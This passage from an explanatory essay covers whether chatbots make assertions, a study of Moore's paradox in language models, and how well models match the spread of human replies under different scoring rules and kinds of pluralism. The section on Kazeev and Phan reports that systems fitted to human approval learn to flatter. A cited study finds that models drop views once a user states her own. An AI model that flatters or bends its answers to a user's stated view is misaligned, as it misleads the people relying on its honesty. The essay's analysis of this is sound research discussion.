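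But Bob may owe the chatbot nothing because no one can wrong a chatbot, even if its answers depend on his goals just as a cooperative speaker's would. Almotahari allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a small child who owes none in return. He attributes this to the adult's role as caretaker and the difference in their abilities. A defender of models could say that an assistant and its user are hardly equals either. To rule this out, Almotahari would have to show that the part of respect that creates obligations is also the part that helps people learn from one another.

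Almotahari has some evidence for that. If hearers discover that a speaker didn't care about getting things right for them, they lose a reason to believe what he said. They might still believe him because of his record, but then they are treating him more like an instrument. Almotahari accepts that people can learn from a model as they do from a reliable clock. His conclusion therefore concerns one way of passing on knowledge, for which he reserves the word "assertion".

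This also explains his answer to Freiman and Miller, which is that the employee cooperates with the passengers and the computer doesn't. He adds an exception for an employee who makes the announcement as a mindless routine. The exception is awkward for him because many airport announcements probably are routine, and passengers walk to the gate without checking whether the speaker was paying attention.

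Almotahari then questions whether models know what sentences mean. A person who understands winning at chess knows which final positions count as wins and also that players normally try to reach them. Likewise, he suggests, understanding truth includes knowing how to aim at it for a hearer's sake. On this view, a system that can't do this doesn't understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, so it is hard to see how it could know what the sentence means. He presents this as a challenge to those who think models know what sentences mean, and admits that it depends on a contestable theory of concepts.

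### What the hearer and the community contribute

Grice explains meaning by the speaker's intentions, while Leighton starts from what happens to the words afterwards. Suppose someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a piece of paper, without meaning to tell anyone anything. On a strict reading of Grice the note means nothing, yet a passer-by can read it and take an umbrella. Much ordinary talk would also fail to count as language if it had to meet Grice's conditions. Leighton gives the examples of a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie without having formed three nested intentions, and of "How's it going?", which often isn't meant to produce any belief.

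Leighton concludes that models already take part in linguistic practice. People use the models' output to draw inferences and make plans, and the output changes when someone corrects it. In his view, models respond to norms in this way but don't own them, which would mean treating their claims as commitments and answering for them.

The scribbled note supports a slightly weaker claim, that words can inform a reader even if nobody meant to inform her. It doesn't show that anybody *told* her it was raining, and if the day turns out dry, she has no one to blame. Readers are also quick to make sense of a message, as the octopus story showed.

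Public convention has a similar limit. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) reports the philosopher Reto Gubelmann's view that utterances get their meaning from a community's practices, and that a model can learn from the traces these practices leave in training data. That would explain why a chatbot's "I'm so sorry" means what it does in English. But Gubelmann denies that current models perform speech acts. A parrot that squawks "I promise" hasn't promised anything, even though the words have their usual meaning.

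Perhaps someone else makes the assertion through the chatbot. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position, since no person has chosen or approved the particular sentence. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also rejects the comparison. He thinks responsibility is best assigned to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

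### Between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne think both sides have good arguments because chatbots fall in between. Their first example is a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may have only a muddled idea of what a zoo is, little grasp of what her parents know, and no concern for her reputation. It seems wrong to say that she has asserted nothing, but also a stretch to say that she has done what her older brother does when he reports the same trip. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, which has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only partially.

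Chatbots have a different mix of features from toddlers. Unlike most two-year-olds, they defend their claims when challenged and often withdraw them when shown to be wrong. As evidence of something like belief, Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found directions in the internal activity of two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. There is less evidence for intentions. Other researchers have found internal states that trigger a task, such as translating into Spanish, across many different prompts, and Williams and Bayne suggest that these states play part of the role of an intention.

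Some philosophers deny that speech acts come in degrees. Green and Michel (2022) doubt that anyone can partly promise or partly bet. They are probably right about betting, since the money is either at stake or not. Assertion seems more gradual, at least in children, since parents would struggle to name the day their child's noises became statements. A harder problem is deciding what doesn't count as a proto-asserter. Williams and Bayne themselves raise the worry that the self-cleaning thermometer might qualify. Requiring more features makes the thermometer less of a problem, but then people have to decide which features count most, which the two sides already disagreed about.

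### Moore's paradox

If asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, some sentences should sound absurd even though they could be true. The standard example of this puzzle, called Moore's paradox after the philosopher G. E. Moore, is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." It often rains without a given person believing it, but saying so sounds absurd only when the speaker is that person and is talking about the present.

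In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues report what they describe as the first test of Moore's paradox in language models. They took 200 plain statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and wrote three versions of each. Adding "but I don't believe that" made the paradoxical version, "but that's okay" a harmless one, and "but it isn't" a contradiction. They told each model that a woman called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether what she said made sense. They tested 12 models, each with step-by-step reasoning on and off: four from the Qwen3.5 family, four from K2-Horizon, three from Gemma 4, and Claude Haiku 5.5.

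Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the paradoxical sentences less often, and the contradictions least often, as people do. Haiku with reasoning was the only exception. Rewording the paradoxical sentences didn't make any model family accept them more often, so the models weren't just matching a famous string of words.

Zheng and colleagues then put the same sentence in a different situation. A teacher asks pupils to read out the line on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed, so she reads this out and adds that she doesn't believe it. She sounds sensible here because she never asserted that the gate was closed. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models classified a sentence as making sense when it was moved to this classroom.

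| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet line, then "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet line, then "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last row is the important control. "It's my turn" isn't on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it, and the classroom setting does little to excuse her. Most of the models' judgments therefore depended on whether she was asserting or reading.

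A model could get this right by working out what Robin must believe. It could also get it right by drawing on what philosophers have written about the paradox, and the Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning traces. To tell these apart, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. Its rule for a listener is

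*L*(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*(*u* | *s*)

Here *s* is a state that Robin might be in, including her evidence and beliefs, and *u* is what she says. *P*(*s*) is how likely the state was before she spoke, and *S*(*u* | *s*) is the probability that a speaker in that state would say *u*. If a speaker in some state would never say *u*, then *S* is zero and so is *L*, however likely the state was, and a listener who reasons about the speaker should rule that state out.

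Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each of 12 states. In separate prompts, it rated how likely she was to be in each state, given what she had said. In one state, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling stops her believing it. For example, she might have seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and still expect to fall through. Nearly all the models rated her as able to say that the skywalk is not safe, and most ruled out her saying "It's safe, but I don't believe that". When rating what Robin would say, most models therefore followed the norm that people assert what they believe, even against their evidence.

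In the role of listener, many of the same models named this visitor as someone who might have said the paradoxical sentence. Without reasoning, the listener ratings allowed between 2 and 34 per cent of the states that the speaker ratings had ruled out, depending on the model family. With reasoning, they allowed between 27 and 58 per cent. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent in every state.

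The reasoning traces suggest that the models instead often relied on a rule about assertion or the paradox. When the sentence came without a context, 70 per cent of the traces rejected it on that basis. None of the 1,741 traces derived what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues treat the traces as supporting evidence only, because a written trace need not match the computation that produced the answer.

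The study used one sentence pattern in English, and none of its open-weight models has more than 36 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. People rank the sentences as the models do, but the study didn't run the consistency test on them to check whether their judgments as listeners agree with their judgments as speakers. Williams and Bayne mention evidence that adults often rely on rough shortcuts in conversation instead of careful reasoning about minds, so people might fail the test in places too.

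The results don't show whether models believe what they assert, because all the questions were about Robin. A system with no beliefs could learn that people shouldn't assert what they don't believe, and could avoid paradoxical sentences about itself for the same reason that it avoids bad grammar. The fact that a chatbot never says "Paris is the capital of France, but I don't believe it" is therefore very weak evidence that it believes anything about Paris. Experiments like Marks and Tegmark's are more relevant, because they connect what a model says to an internal state that tracks truth. The Moore study is better evidence about how models interpret what others say. On Grice's account, hearers work out what speakers have in mind, and most of these models did not consistently use what they had "learned" about speakers to do so.

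### Asking and checking

Bob can have the right intentions and still misread his friend. People in a conversation rely on common ground, which is roughly what they both take to be true. They have to keep repairing it, for example by saying "right" or "I see", or by asking what the other person meant. Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared human turns in recorded dialogues with turns that models generated at the same points. The models produced fewer clarifying questions and acknowledgements, and more often wrote as if both sides already understood each other. Those models are now several generations old, so we can infer little from the study about the size of the gap in current assistants.

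At about the same time, researchers were testing language models on the more general ability to keep track of what other people know. Williams and Bayne report that early results were encouraging, but that more detailed tests showed the ability was brittle.

Gvoždiak describes the problem from the user's side as "context frustration", when people give a model more and more context, get less and less understanding in return, and end up doing the work of both parties. Someone who wants help with the message about the job may have to explain that the friend hates pity, had three interviews, and makes jokes when she is upset, all of which Bob already knows. Gvoždiak offers no measurements, and an assistant could spare the user much of the typing by asking two good questions.

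But more questions wouldn't necessarily mean more understanding. "Do you want to talk, or shall I take your mind off it?" is a good reply to the friend, and would be among the thirty questions that the hundred people send. If she says she'd rather not talk, Bob changes the subject. A system that asked the same question but kept talking about the job after she gave that answer would seem as considerate as Bob to anyone who saw only its first reply.

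## One correct reply or a distribution: two different targets

We can compare a model's first reply with the best message anyone might have sent the friend, or collect a thousand of its first replies and compare their distribution with that of the hundred people's replies. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and people who say that a model gets conversation right don't always say which they mean.

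### One coin, three tasks

In *Express Your Doubts*, a revised version of their earlier paper, Wagner and Abend (2026) separate three tasks that are easy to confuse. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 60 per cent of the time.

Distribution estimation means giving each output the probability it has in the source of the data. For a language model the source is writing, so the right probability for "heads" after "She tossed the coin and it came up" is the share of such passages that continue with "heads". If writers choose "heads" more often than "tails", this could be 75 per cent. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models favour heads even when the prompt specifies a fair coin.

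Response prediction is the task of returning the one output that scores best. Suppose a coin lands heads on 60 per cent of tosses. Someone who always guesses "heads" will be right 60 per cent of the time, which is the best she can do. If she instead guessed "heads" on a random 60 per cent of tosses and "tails" on the rest, she would be right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). People tend to add some randomness to such guesses anyway.

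Target distribution estimation is the task of finding probabilities that differ from those in the source, such as how often the coin itself lands heads, which here is 0.60. Text is indirect evidence of these probabilities, because what people write down is not a fair sample of what happens. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely say that a banana is yellow.

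So the right probability for "heads" is 0.75, 1 or 0.60, depending on the task. A user who wants the 0.60 can also ask for it directly, and the model can answer "heads, about six times in ten". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the output itself states probabilities. They prefer it to reading token probabilities, though they admit that the probabilities models state are often unreliable.

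A slight change of wording can change the task. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that estimates the distribution should give "are" roughly the probability it has in ordinary writing, perhaps 0.8. If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, the model should answer "are" with a probability close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticise a 2023 study by Hu and Levy for expecting the two figures to agree. Anyone who asks an assistant what people would reply to the friend, and treats the probability of its answer as the share of people who would say that, makes the same mistake.

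For a base model, matching the hundred people is closer to target distribution estimation than to plain distribution estimation, because public text probably contains many more novels, forums and advice columns than private messages between friends. A model that matched public text perfectly could still joke more or less often than friends do in private messages.

### How the scoring rule picks the target

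Let *p* stand for the human probabilities of the four kinds of reply, and *q* for the model's. The log loss on a single reply is −ln *q*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 0.5 and about 3.0 if it was 0.05. Averaged over the replies people actually send, this becomes the cross-entropy:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

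With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that matches the people exactly has a cross-entropy of 1.14 nats. A model that gives sympathy a probability of 0.97 and each of the other kinds 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 2.32 nats, because half of the people send one of the kinds it gave only 0.01.

No other model can beat the one that matches. The difference between its cross-entropy and that of a rival is

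*H*(*p*, *q*) − *H*(*p*, *p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The logarithm of any positive number *x* is at most *x* − 1, and equals it only when *x* is 1. So Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) is at most Σ *p*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ − 1). This simplifies to Σ *q*ᵢ − Σ *p*ᵢ, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The difference is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every kind of reply. The remaining 1.14 nats are there because people differ, and training cannot remove them.

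Accuracy, by contrast, is highest when the model always gives the mode, the most probable human reply, which here is sympathy. Suppose the model produces one kind of reply, and it counts as right if a person drawn at random from the hundred sent the same kind. The chance of a match is Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, an average of the human probabilities weighted by the model's, so it can't exceed the largest human probability. It reaches that maximum when the model puts all its probability on the mode.

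| Model's probabilities (sympathy, question, advice, joke) | Chance of a match | Cross-entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 36.5% | 1.14 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 49% | 2.32 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | infinite |

The model with the highest accuracy has the worst possible cross-entropy. Developers train base models on cross-entropy, which pulls them toward the first row, while training on rewards pulls a model toward whichever reply scores highest.

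An infinite penalty for leaving out jokes may seem excessive. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, make this complaint about perplexity, a standard measure based on cross-entropy. A nearly perfect model that can't produce one particular test sentence gets infinite perplexity, the worst possible score, while a model that occasionally produces rubbish loses very little. Human raters, by contrast, notice rubbish, but a rater who sees one reply at a time can't tell that the system only ever writes "I'm so sorry".

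### Plausible, reasonable and correct

Neither scoring rule measures whether a reply is good, because both take human replies as the standard. "Did you prepare at all?" is a plausible answer to the friend, since some people would send it. A model that matched people perfectly would send it as often as they do.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define two stricter categories in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They add that a developer may set further limits, for example for safety.

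The definition's references to agreement cause trouble because many people can share a mistake. Kazeev and Phan (2026) cite surveys in which the typical respondent in a rich country underestimated how many of the world's children are vaccinated. Such an answer is plausible, and it also counts as reasonable if agreement is enough, even though anyone can look up the true figure. The definition works better if agreement matters only where the evidence leaves the question open. Correct answers can also be implausible, because hardly anyone asked in the street would give the exact vaccination rate.

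Knowing which replies are plausible is a different skill from knowing which are reasonable or correct. A novelist needs the first skill to write dialogue for a tactless uncle, and someone writing to a friend needs it mainly to anticipate how people talk.

### A sum, a treatment, a moral question and a condolence

If you ask thirty schoolchildren to work out 17 × 24, perhaps twenty will write 408 while the others make slips such as 398. A model that matched the class would be wrong a third of the time. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, use mathematics as their example of a case where a good model returns the one correct answer instead of a varied range of wrong ones. But a teacher preparing a lesson on common mistakes wants to see wrong answers such as 398 and know how many children give them. The right target therefore depends on what the output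 is for, even when a question has only one correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues also count mathematical proof-writing among the tasks where it helps to encourage several approaches.

Suppose a patient asks whether a treatment will work, and it works for 70 per cent of people like her. A model that samples in proportion will predict failure for three in ten such patients, while one that always gives the most likely outcome will predict success for all of them. Both omit the 70 per cent figure, which is what she most needs to know, so the model should use target distribution estimation here and put the result into words.

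Her doctors' opinions form another distribution. If 70 doctors out of a hundred make the same diagnosis, it doesn't necessarily have a 70 per cent chance of being right. As Wagner and Abend explain, if judges make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of judges grows. But if the doctors all learned the same mistake at medical school, the chance could be much lower than 70 per cent. If the treatment has unpleasant side effects, whether it is worth having depends on what the patient cares about, so several answers are reasonable.

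The question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" has no answer that people of all backgrounds would accept. A model that always gave the most common view would present it to everybody as settled. A model that sampled views in proportion to how many people hold them would give different users different views, but each user would still hear only one. Someone undecided would probably learn more from the main arguments on each side, and a sociologist would rather have the percentage of people who hold each view.

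The two targets nearly coincide for a message of condolence after a death, since almost everyone sends some version of "I'm so sorry". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on how AI systems should treat disagreement, points out that a concentrated distribution can be entirely appropriate when the population strongly agrees. Narrow output is therefore a mismatch only when replies vary more, as with the friend's lost job, where half of the people do something other than sympathise.

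Even then, Bob can't rely on the shares to decide what to send, because they describe replies to a message that anyone could have sent. If the model is also given the fact that the friend hates pity, the probability of sympathy should fall, perhaps from 0.50 to 0.10, and with each further fact the most likely reply becomes a better guess at a suitable one. The most likely reply can still be unsuitable, because people who know that a friend hates pity sometimes pity her anyway.

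### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define pluralism as a system's ability to represent varied human values and perspectives, and they distinguish three kinds. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate these with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented population, 50 per cent want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want expansion with exemptions and 20 per cent want no change.

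**Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political scientist's term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model outputs the whole of *W*(*x*), the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, usually in one response. Asked about car-free streets, it would set out all three positions, whatever their popularity. Sorensen and colleagues think this suits advice, and *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends it for applications that help people decide how to vote. The chief danger is false balance, which occurs if whoever lists the reasonable views includes one that the evidence doesn't support.

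Current models leave out many of the views people hold. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the range of people's views eight models covered on 60 questions, using 1,208 participants representative of the United States. The models' average scores ran from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1.0 would be complete coverage. Developers can train models for coverage directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained this way covered more views than one that was only prompted to give several. That study scored answers with a program that checks whether each view follows from the text. *VITAL* (2025), a set of tests on health questions, found that this kind of scoring seems to favour answers with more sentences, so some reported gains in coverage may reflect length.

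**Steerable pluralism** means taking a particular view on request. Given the question *x* and an attribute *a*, such as a value or a school of thought, the model produces a response that faithfully reflects *a*. For example, a user might ask for an answer on car-free streets that prioritises access for people with limited mobility. An answer can change with the request and still misrepresent the attribute. A model told to reply as an elderly villager may produce a caricature, and Sorensen and colleagues warn of this flattening when the attribute is broad. Their suggested uses include customised writing help, and *Decentralising LLM Alignment* suggests video game characters, who should stay consistent from one conversation to the next.

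**Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the same proportions as some population. In Wu and Bodhwani's notation, the requirement is

*P*ₘ(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*ₕ(*y* | *x*, *g*)

where *y* is an answer, *x* the question, *g* the group of people that serves as the reference, and the subscripts stand for model and humans. Over many runs, half of the answers on car-free streets should favour broad expansion. This is what a researcher needs who wants to try out a survey on simulated respondents. It also means that a harmful opinion appears as often as people hold it, unless the developer sets limits. And Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT ought to match.

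A model can have one of these properties without the others, and the friend's message shows how poorly one can substitute for another. An answer that set out every view would help someone who asked how people respond to bad news, but a text that sympathised, asked a question, gave advice and made a joke would be strange to receive. Overton pluralism would fail in that case, and a steerable model that could write the message in Bob's manner would be more useful.

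Defenders of the models appeal to the ability to produce a fitting reply anywhere in the range, which isn't exactly the same as any of the three. This ability requires coverage across many separate replies, but not the right proportions. If a model joked 1 per cent of the time instead of 5, and offered sympathy that much more often, it would still cover all four kinds of reply, and its cross-entropy would rise only from 1.14 to 1.18 nats. A poor match with human shares is weak evidence against the ability, unless some kinds of reply have almost disappeared.

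*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects to all three definitions because they measure a set of possible outputs, and no user sees the whole set. It proposes checking instead whether disagreement stays visible after a particular user expresses a view. The objection applies most to distributional pluralism. It applies less to a single answer containing every reasonable view, because the user does see that answer. But the model may stop including every view once the user argues with it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in open discussions, and found that the answers covered fewer of those claims when the user revealed her own belief.

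### The best case for a single answer

Wagner and Abend use the shape of the Earth as an example. In figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults, 80 per cent say it is round, 10 per cent say it is flat and 10 per cent are unsure. A model that sampled in these proportions would tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. They also object that, even if every opinion deserved a hearing, each user would get one opinion and no sign of the rest. They would prefer the model to tell every user that most people think the Earth is round, that the scientific evidence supports them, and that a minority disagrees.

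Kazeev and Phan give a more general reason not to copy people. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but in the moment they reward agreement and confidence, as the popularity of unreliable health advice on social media shows. A system fitted to those reactions learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would require AI to meet minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for law, and allow variety only once those are met.

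This seems right about the Earth and about the patient's chances. But the answer Wagner and Abend recommend includes a report of what people believe, so a model has to estimate the distribution of beliefs to give it. Their argument counts against *sampling* from popular opinion, but it doesn't make knowing popular opinion any less valuable.

The floor is also less useful in personal conversation. It excludes a lie about the friend's prospects, but it leaves dozens of honest, kind messages and no way to rank them. Kazeev and Phan suggest judging help with relationships by results, such as whether a relationship mends, instead of by how much people like the advice. That might rule out bad messages, but two good ones could have equally good results, and Bob can't send both to compare them. Kazeev and Phan also leave open a wide range of legitimate choices.

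### The best case for a distribution

A single best answer is wrong for some purposes, such as simulating a survey. If every simulated respondent sympathised, the results would mislead the researcher, however kind each message was.

Ordinary conversation gives another reason. Bob writes to a few friends, but one assistant may draft messages for millions of people. If it always drafted the most common kind of message, the kinds that make up the other half of what people write would disappear from those conversations, and no one reading a single draft would notice.

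Hashimoto and colleagues measured this trade-off in a small dialogue model trained on Reddit comments and responses. They had 20 online workers rate how typical each sentence was, then used a classifier to tell human sentences from generated ones based on that rating and the model's probability for the sentence. Their score is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means the two kinds of sentence are indistinguishable and 0 means they are easy to tell apart. At a temperature of 1, the score was 0.56. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the quality component from 0.56 to 0.92 but cut the diversity component from 1.00 to 0.57, and the overall score fell to 0.49. Human ratings alone would have shown a large improvement. The model is far weaker than current ones, so the figures are of historical interest, but the reason raters miss the loss of diversity hasn't changed.

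One objection to sampling replies in the human proportions is that the friend gets only one message. She would have a one in twenty chance of getting a joke, whatever she is like. When people send jokes, most of them probably know that their friend will laugh. Suppose that half of all friends like jokes at such moments and get them in 10 per cent of replies, while the other half hate them and never get one. Jokes then make up 5 per cent of all replies. A model that joked in 10 per cent of its replies to the people who hate jokes, and never to anyone else, would match that share exactly. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example, in which a model reverses the preferences of two equal groups and still fits the total perfectly.

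Matching therefore has to be judged relative to the situation, which may never occur twice. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, explain that a probability can be read as how often something happens over many repetitions or as someone's degree of belief. The hundred people's replies give frequencies for the message alone. But no one can collect a hundred replies for Bob's exact situation, with this friend, on this day, and with everything he knows about her, so a probability there can only be a judgment about what he might send. A model could still make that judgment well or badly, but researchers would have to test it over many different cases, because they have only one observation of each.

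Defenders of matching could also change the reference population. Hashimoto and colleagues note that it could be experts rather than people in general. A model might aim to match the distribution of replies from people who are good at comforting others, which would keep the variety and remove most of the insults. But someone would have to choose those people, and judges who disagree about whether a joke can be comforting would choose different people.

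## The range of human replies, and how closely models match it

The hundred people's replies to the friend are invented. To study how real replies vary, researchers ask many people to continue the same context and compare what they write or say. The amount of variation is called human production variability. People may reply differently because they want to do different things, such as sympathise or find out what happened, or because they word the same intention differently.

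### How much people vary

One way to measure the variation is to calculate how far apart two human replies to the same context are. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) uses three distances, each running from 0 to 1. The lexical distance is the share of words across both replies that have no match in the other reply. "Oh no, I'm so sorry" and "I'm so sorry to hear that" have eleven words between them, and five have no match, so the distance is 5/11, or 0.45. "What rotten luck" is at distance 1 from both, though it expresses similar sympathy. The paper therefore also compares the order of the parts of speech, and the meaning. To compare meaning, a program turns each reply into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists.

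They applied these distances to human texts that other researchers had collected for four tasks, and then to repeated samples from one model per task.

| Task | Human texts | Variation among people | Model's variation compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into German | 10 versions of each of 500 sentences | Low | Far too low |
| Simplifying a sentence | 10 versions of each of 2,000 sentences | Low | Somewhat too low |
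| Writing a story | At least 5 for each of 759 prompts | High in words and content, low in grammar | Moderately too high |
| Replying in a conversation | 5 for each of 1,028 conversations | Highest on all three distances | Moderately too high |

A translator has to say what the original says, while someone in a conversation chooses both what to say and how to say it. But the measured variation in dialogue may be a little inflated. Some of the people wrote up to three replies to the same conversation, so they could have made them different on purpose. Their instructions also discouraged short generic replies like "Sure", which are common in real text messages.

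The models varied less than people in some cases and more in others. Ten human translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, while all ten samples from the translation model contained "vorsichtig reagiert". When a speaker in one conversation had to take a business call, the people all told him to go ahead, but one of the dialogue model's replies was "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". The model's replies to a marriage proposal varied about as much as people's by these distances, but some of them made no sense. A model can therefore vary as much as people do without covering the replies that people would give.

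All four models are small and old. Current assistants more often err by varying too little, which has a lot to do with post-training.

### One human reply or several

Variation in human replies also makes it hard to score dialogue systems automatically. Suppose someone calls the emergency services to report a break-in, and the scoring program compares the system's reply with a single human reply, "When was this break-in?" A system that asks whether anyone is hurt gets a low score even though its reply is good.

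Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, had online workers write four more replies for each of 6,740 points in 1,000 conversations. They then took replies from four dialogue systems and from people, and scored each one against the most similar human reply in the collection. The table gives the scores of the best system and of people on five common measures. The first three count overlapping words in different ways, and the last two compare lists of numbers that represent the words.

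| Measure | Best system, one reference | People, one reference | Best system, several | People, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.106 | 0.164 |
| METEOR | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.112 | 0.146 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.209 | 0.168 | 0.304 | 0.350 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.619 | 0.613 |
| Greedy Matching | 0.717 | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.756 |

With one reference, at least one system scored higher than people on every measure. This is probably because people tend to say something specific, which another person's reply rarely matches, while the systems of 2019 produced common words that overlap a little with almost any reply. With several references, people scored much higher than the systems on the word-overlap measures. Gupta and colleagues conclude that people consistently rank higher when several references are used, but this is slightly too strong, since one system still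 scored just above people on the last two measures.

The scores also agreed better with human ratings, though still weakly. For BLEU-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Agreement improved quickly up to about five references and levelled off at around eight, and Gupta and colleagues infer that four to eight replies cover the possible replies well enough. That may be enough for average scores, but it is too few to capture rare replies reliably. If one person in twenty jokes, there is about a 66 per cent chance (0.95⁸) that none of eight people will, and a system that jokes would then lose marks for something people do.

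### Forty readers and the next word

Single words are easier to compare than whole replies, because two people either wrote the same word or they didn't. For the Provo Corpus, about 40 people supplied the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 short English passages. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compared these answers with repeated samples from GPT-2, the much larger open model BLOOM, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

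They used the total variation distance,

TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

which is the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no word in common. For the friend's message, a model that always sympathised would be at a distance of 0.50 from the hundred people, because half of its probability would have to move to the other three kinds of reply.

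Two groups drawn from the same readers were 0.42 apart on average, because about twenty people are too few to estimate precisely how common each word is. BLOOM was 0.61 from the readers, GPT-2 was 0.64 and ChatGPT was 0.76. Asking ChatGPT for forty options in a single prompt raised its distance to 0.82. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60 per cent of GPT-2's distributions with human ones before the distances looked human.

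The mismatch was largest where the readers disagreed most. This is a concern for conversation, where many replies are plausible. Grouping words with similar meanings gave much the same result, so the mismatch didn't come only from the models choosing different synonyms. Training GPT-2 further on passages from the corpus didn't reduce the mismatch.

### Better at predicting than people

A study from two years earlier seems to point the other way. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in passages from web pages. After each guess, they saw the right answer. People were right 29 per cent of the time over 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player. Seven people made more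 than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, and still scored about average.

In a second game, 54 people saw a passage with two candidate tokens and gave the probability that each was the real one. They did worse than a small version of GPT-2, probably in part because people find it hard to state probabilities. The players in both games also had little practice with tokens. The gap in the first game narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, but it is unclear how much of this came from removing awkward tokens.

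People wrote far more coherent text than these small models but were worse at predicting text. Predicting someone else's text requires a probability for everything that person might have written, including the surname of a local official or the usual wording of a photo credit, while a writer needs only one good continuation. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better partly because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that they could still be poor at planning what to write.

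The findings that models predict text better than people and that they match people's predictions poorly are compatible, because the two studies measured different things. Shlegeris and colleagues compared each guess with the token the author had written, whereas Ilia and Aziz compared the model's probabilities with the spread of forty readers' answers at the same point in a passage.

Ilia and Aziz's figures show that a model can be well calibrated without closely matching human readers. GPT-2's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, when it gives its most likely next word a probability of 0.3, that word is the author's word in 30 per cent of cases. On the Provo passages, GPT-2 was off by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.14 for the readers' answers treated as a forecast. Yet at individual points in the text, its probabilities were still far from the readers' answers. Similarly,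 a weather forecaster could be well calibrated by announcing a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, even though her forecasts wouldn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

GPT-2 did better than that, since its probabilities changed with the passage. But predicting text well on average, the goal of the first stage of training, is weak evidence that a model has the right spread of replies to a particular message. Most contexts occur only once in the training text, so the text rarely includes the alternatives that other people would have written.

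### Passing as one person

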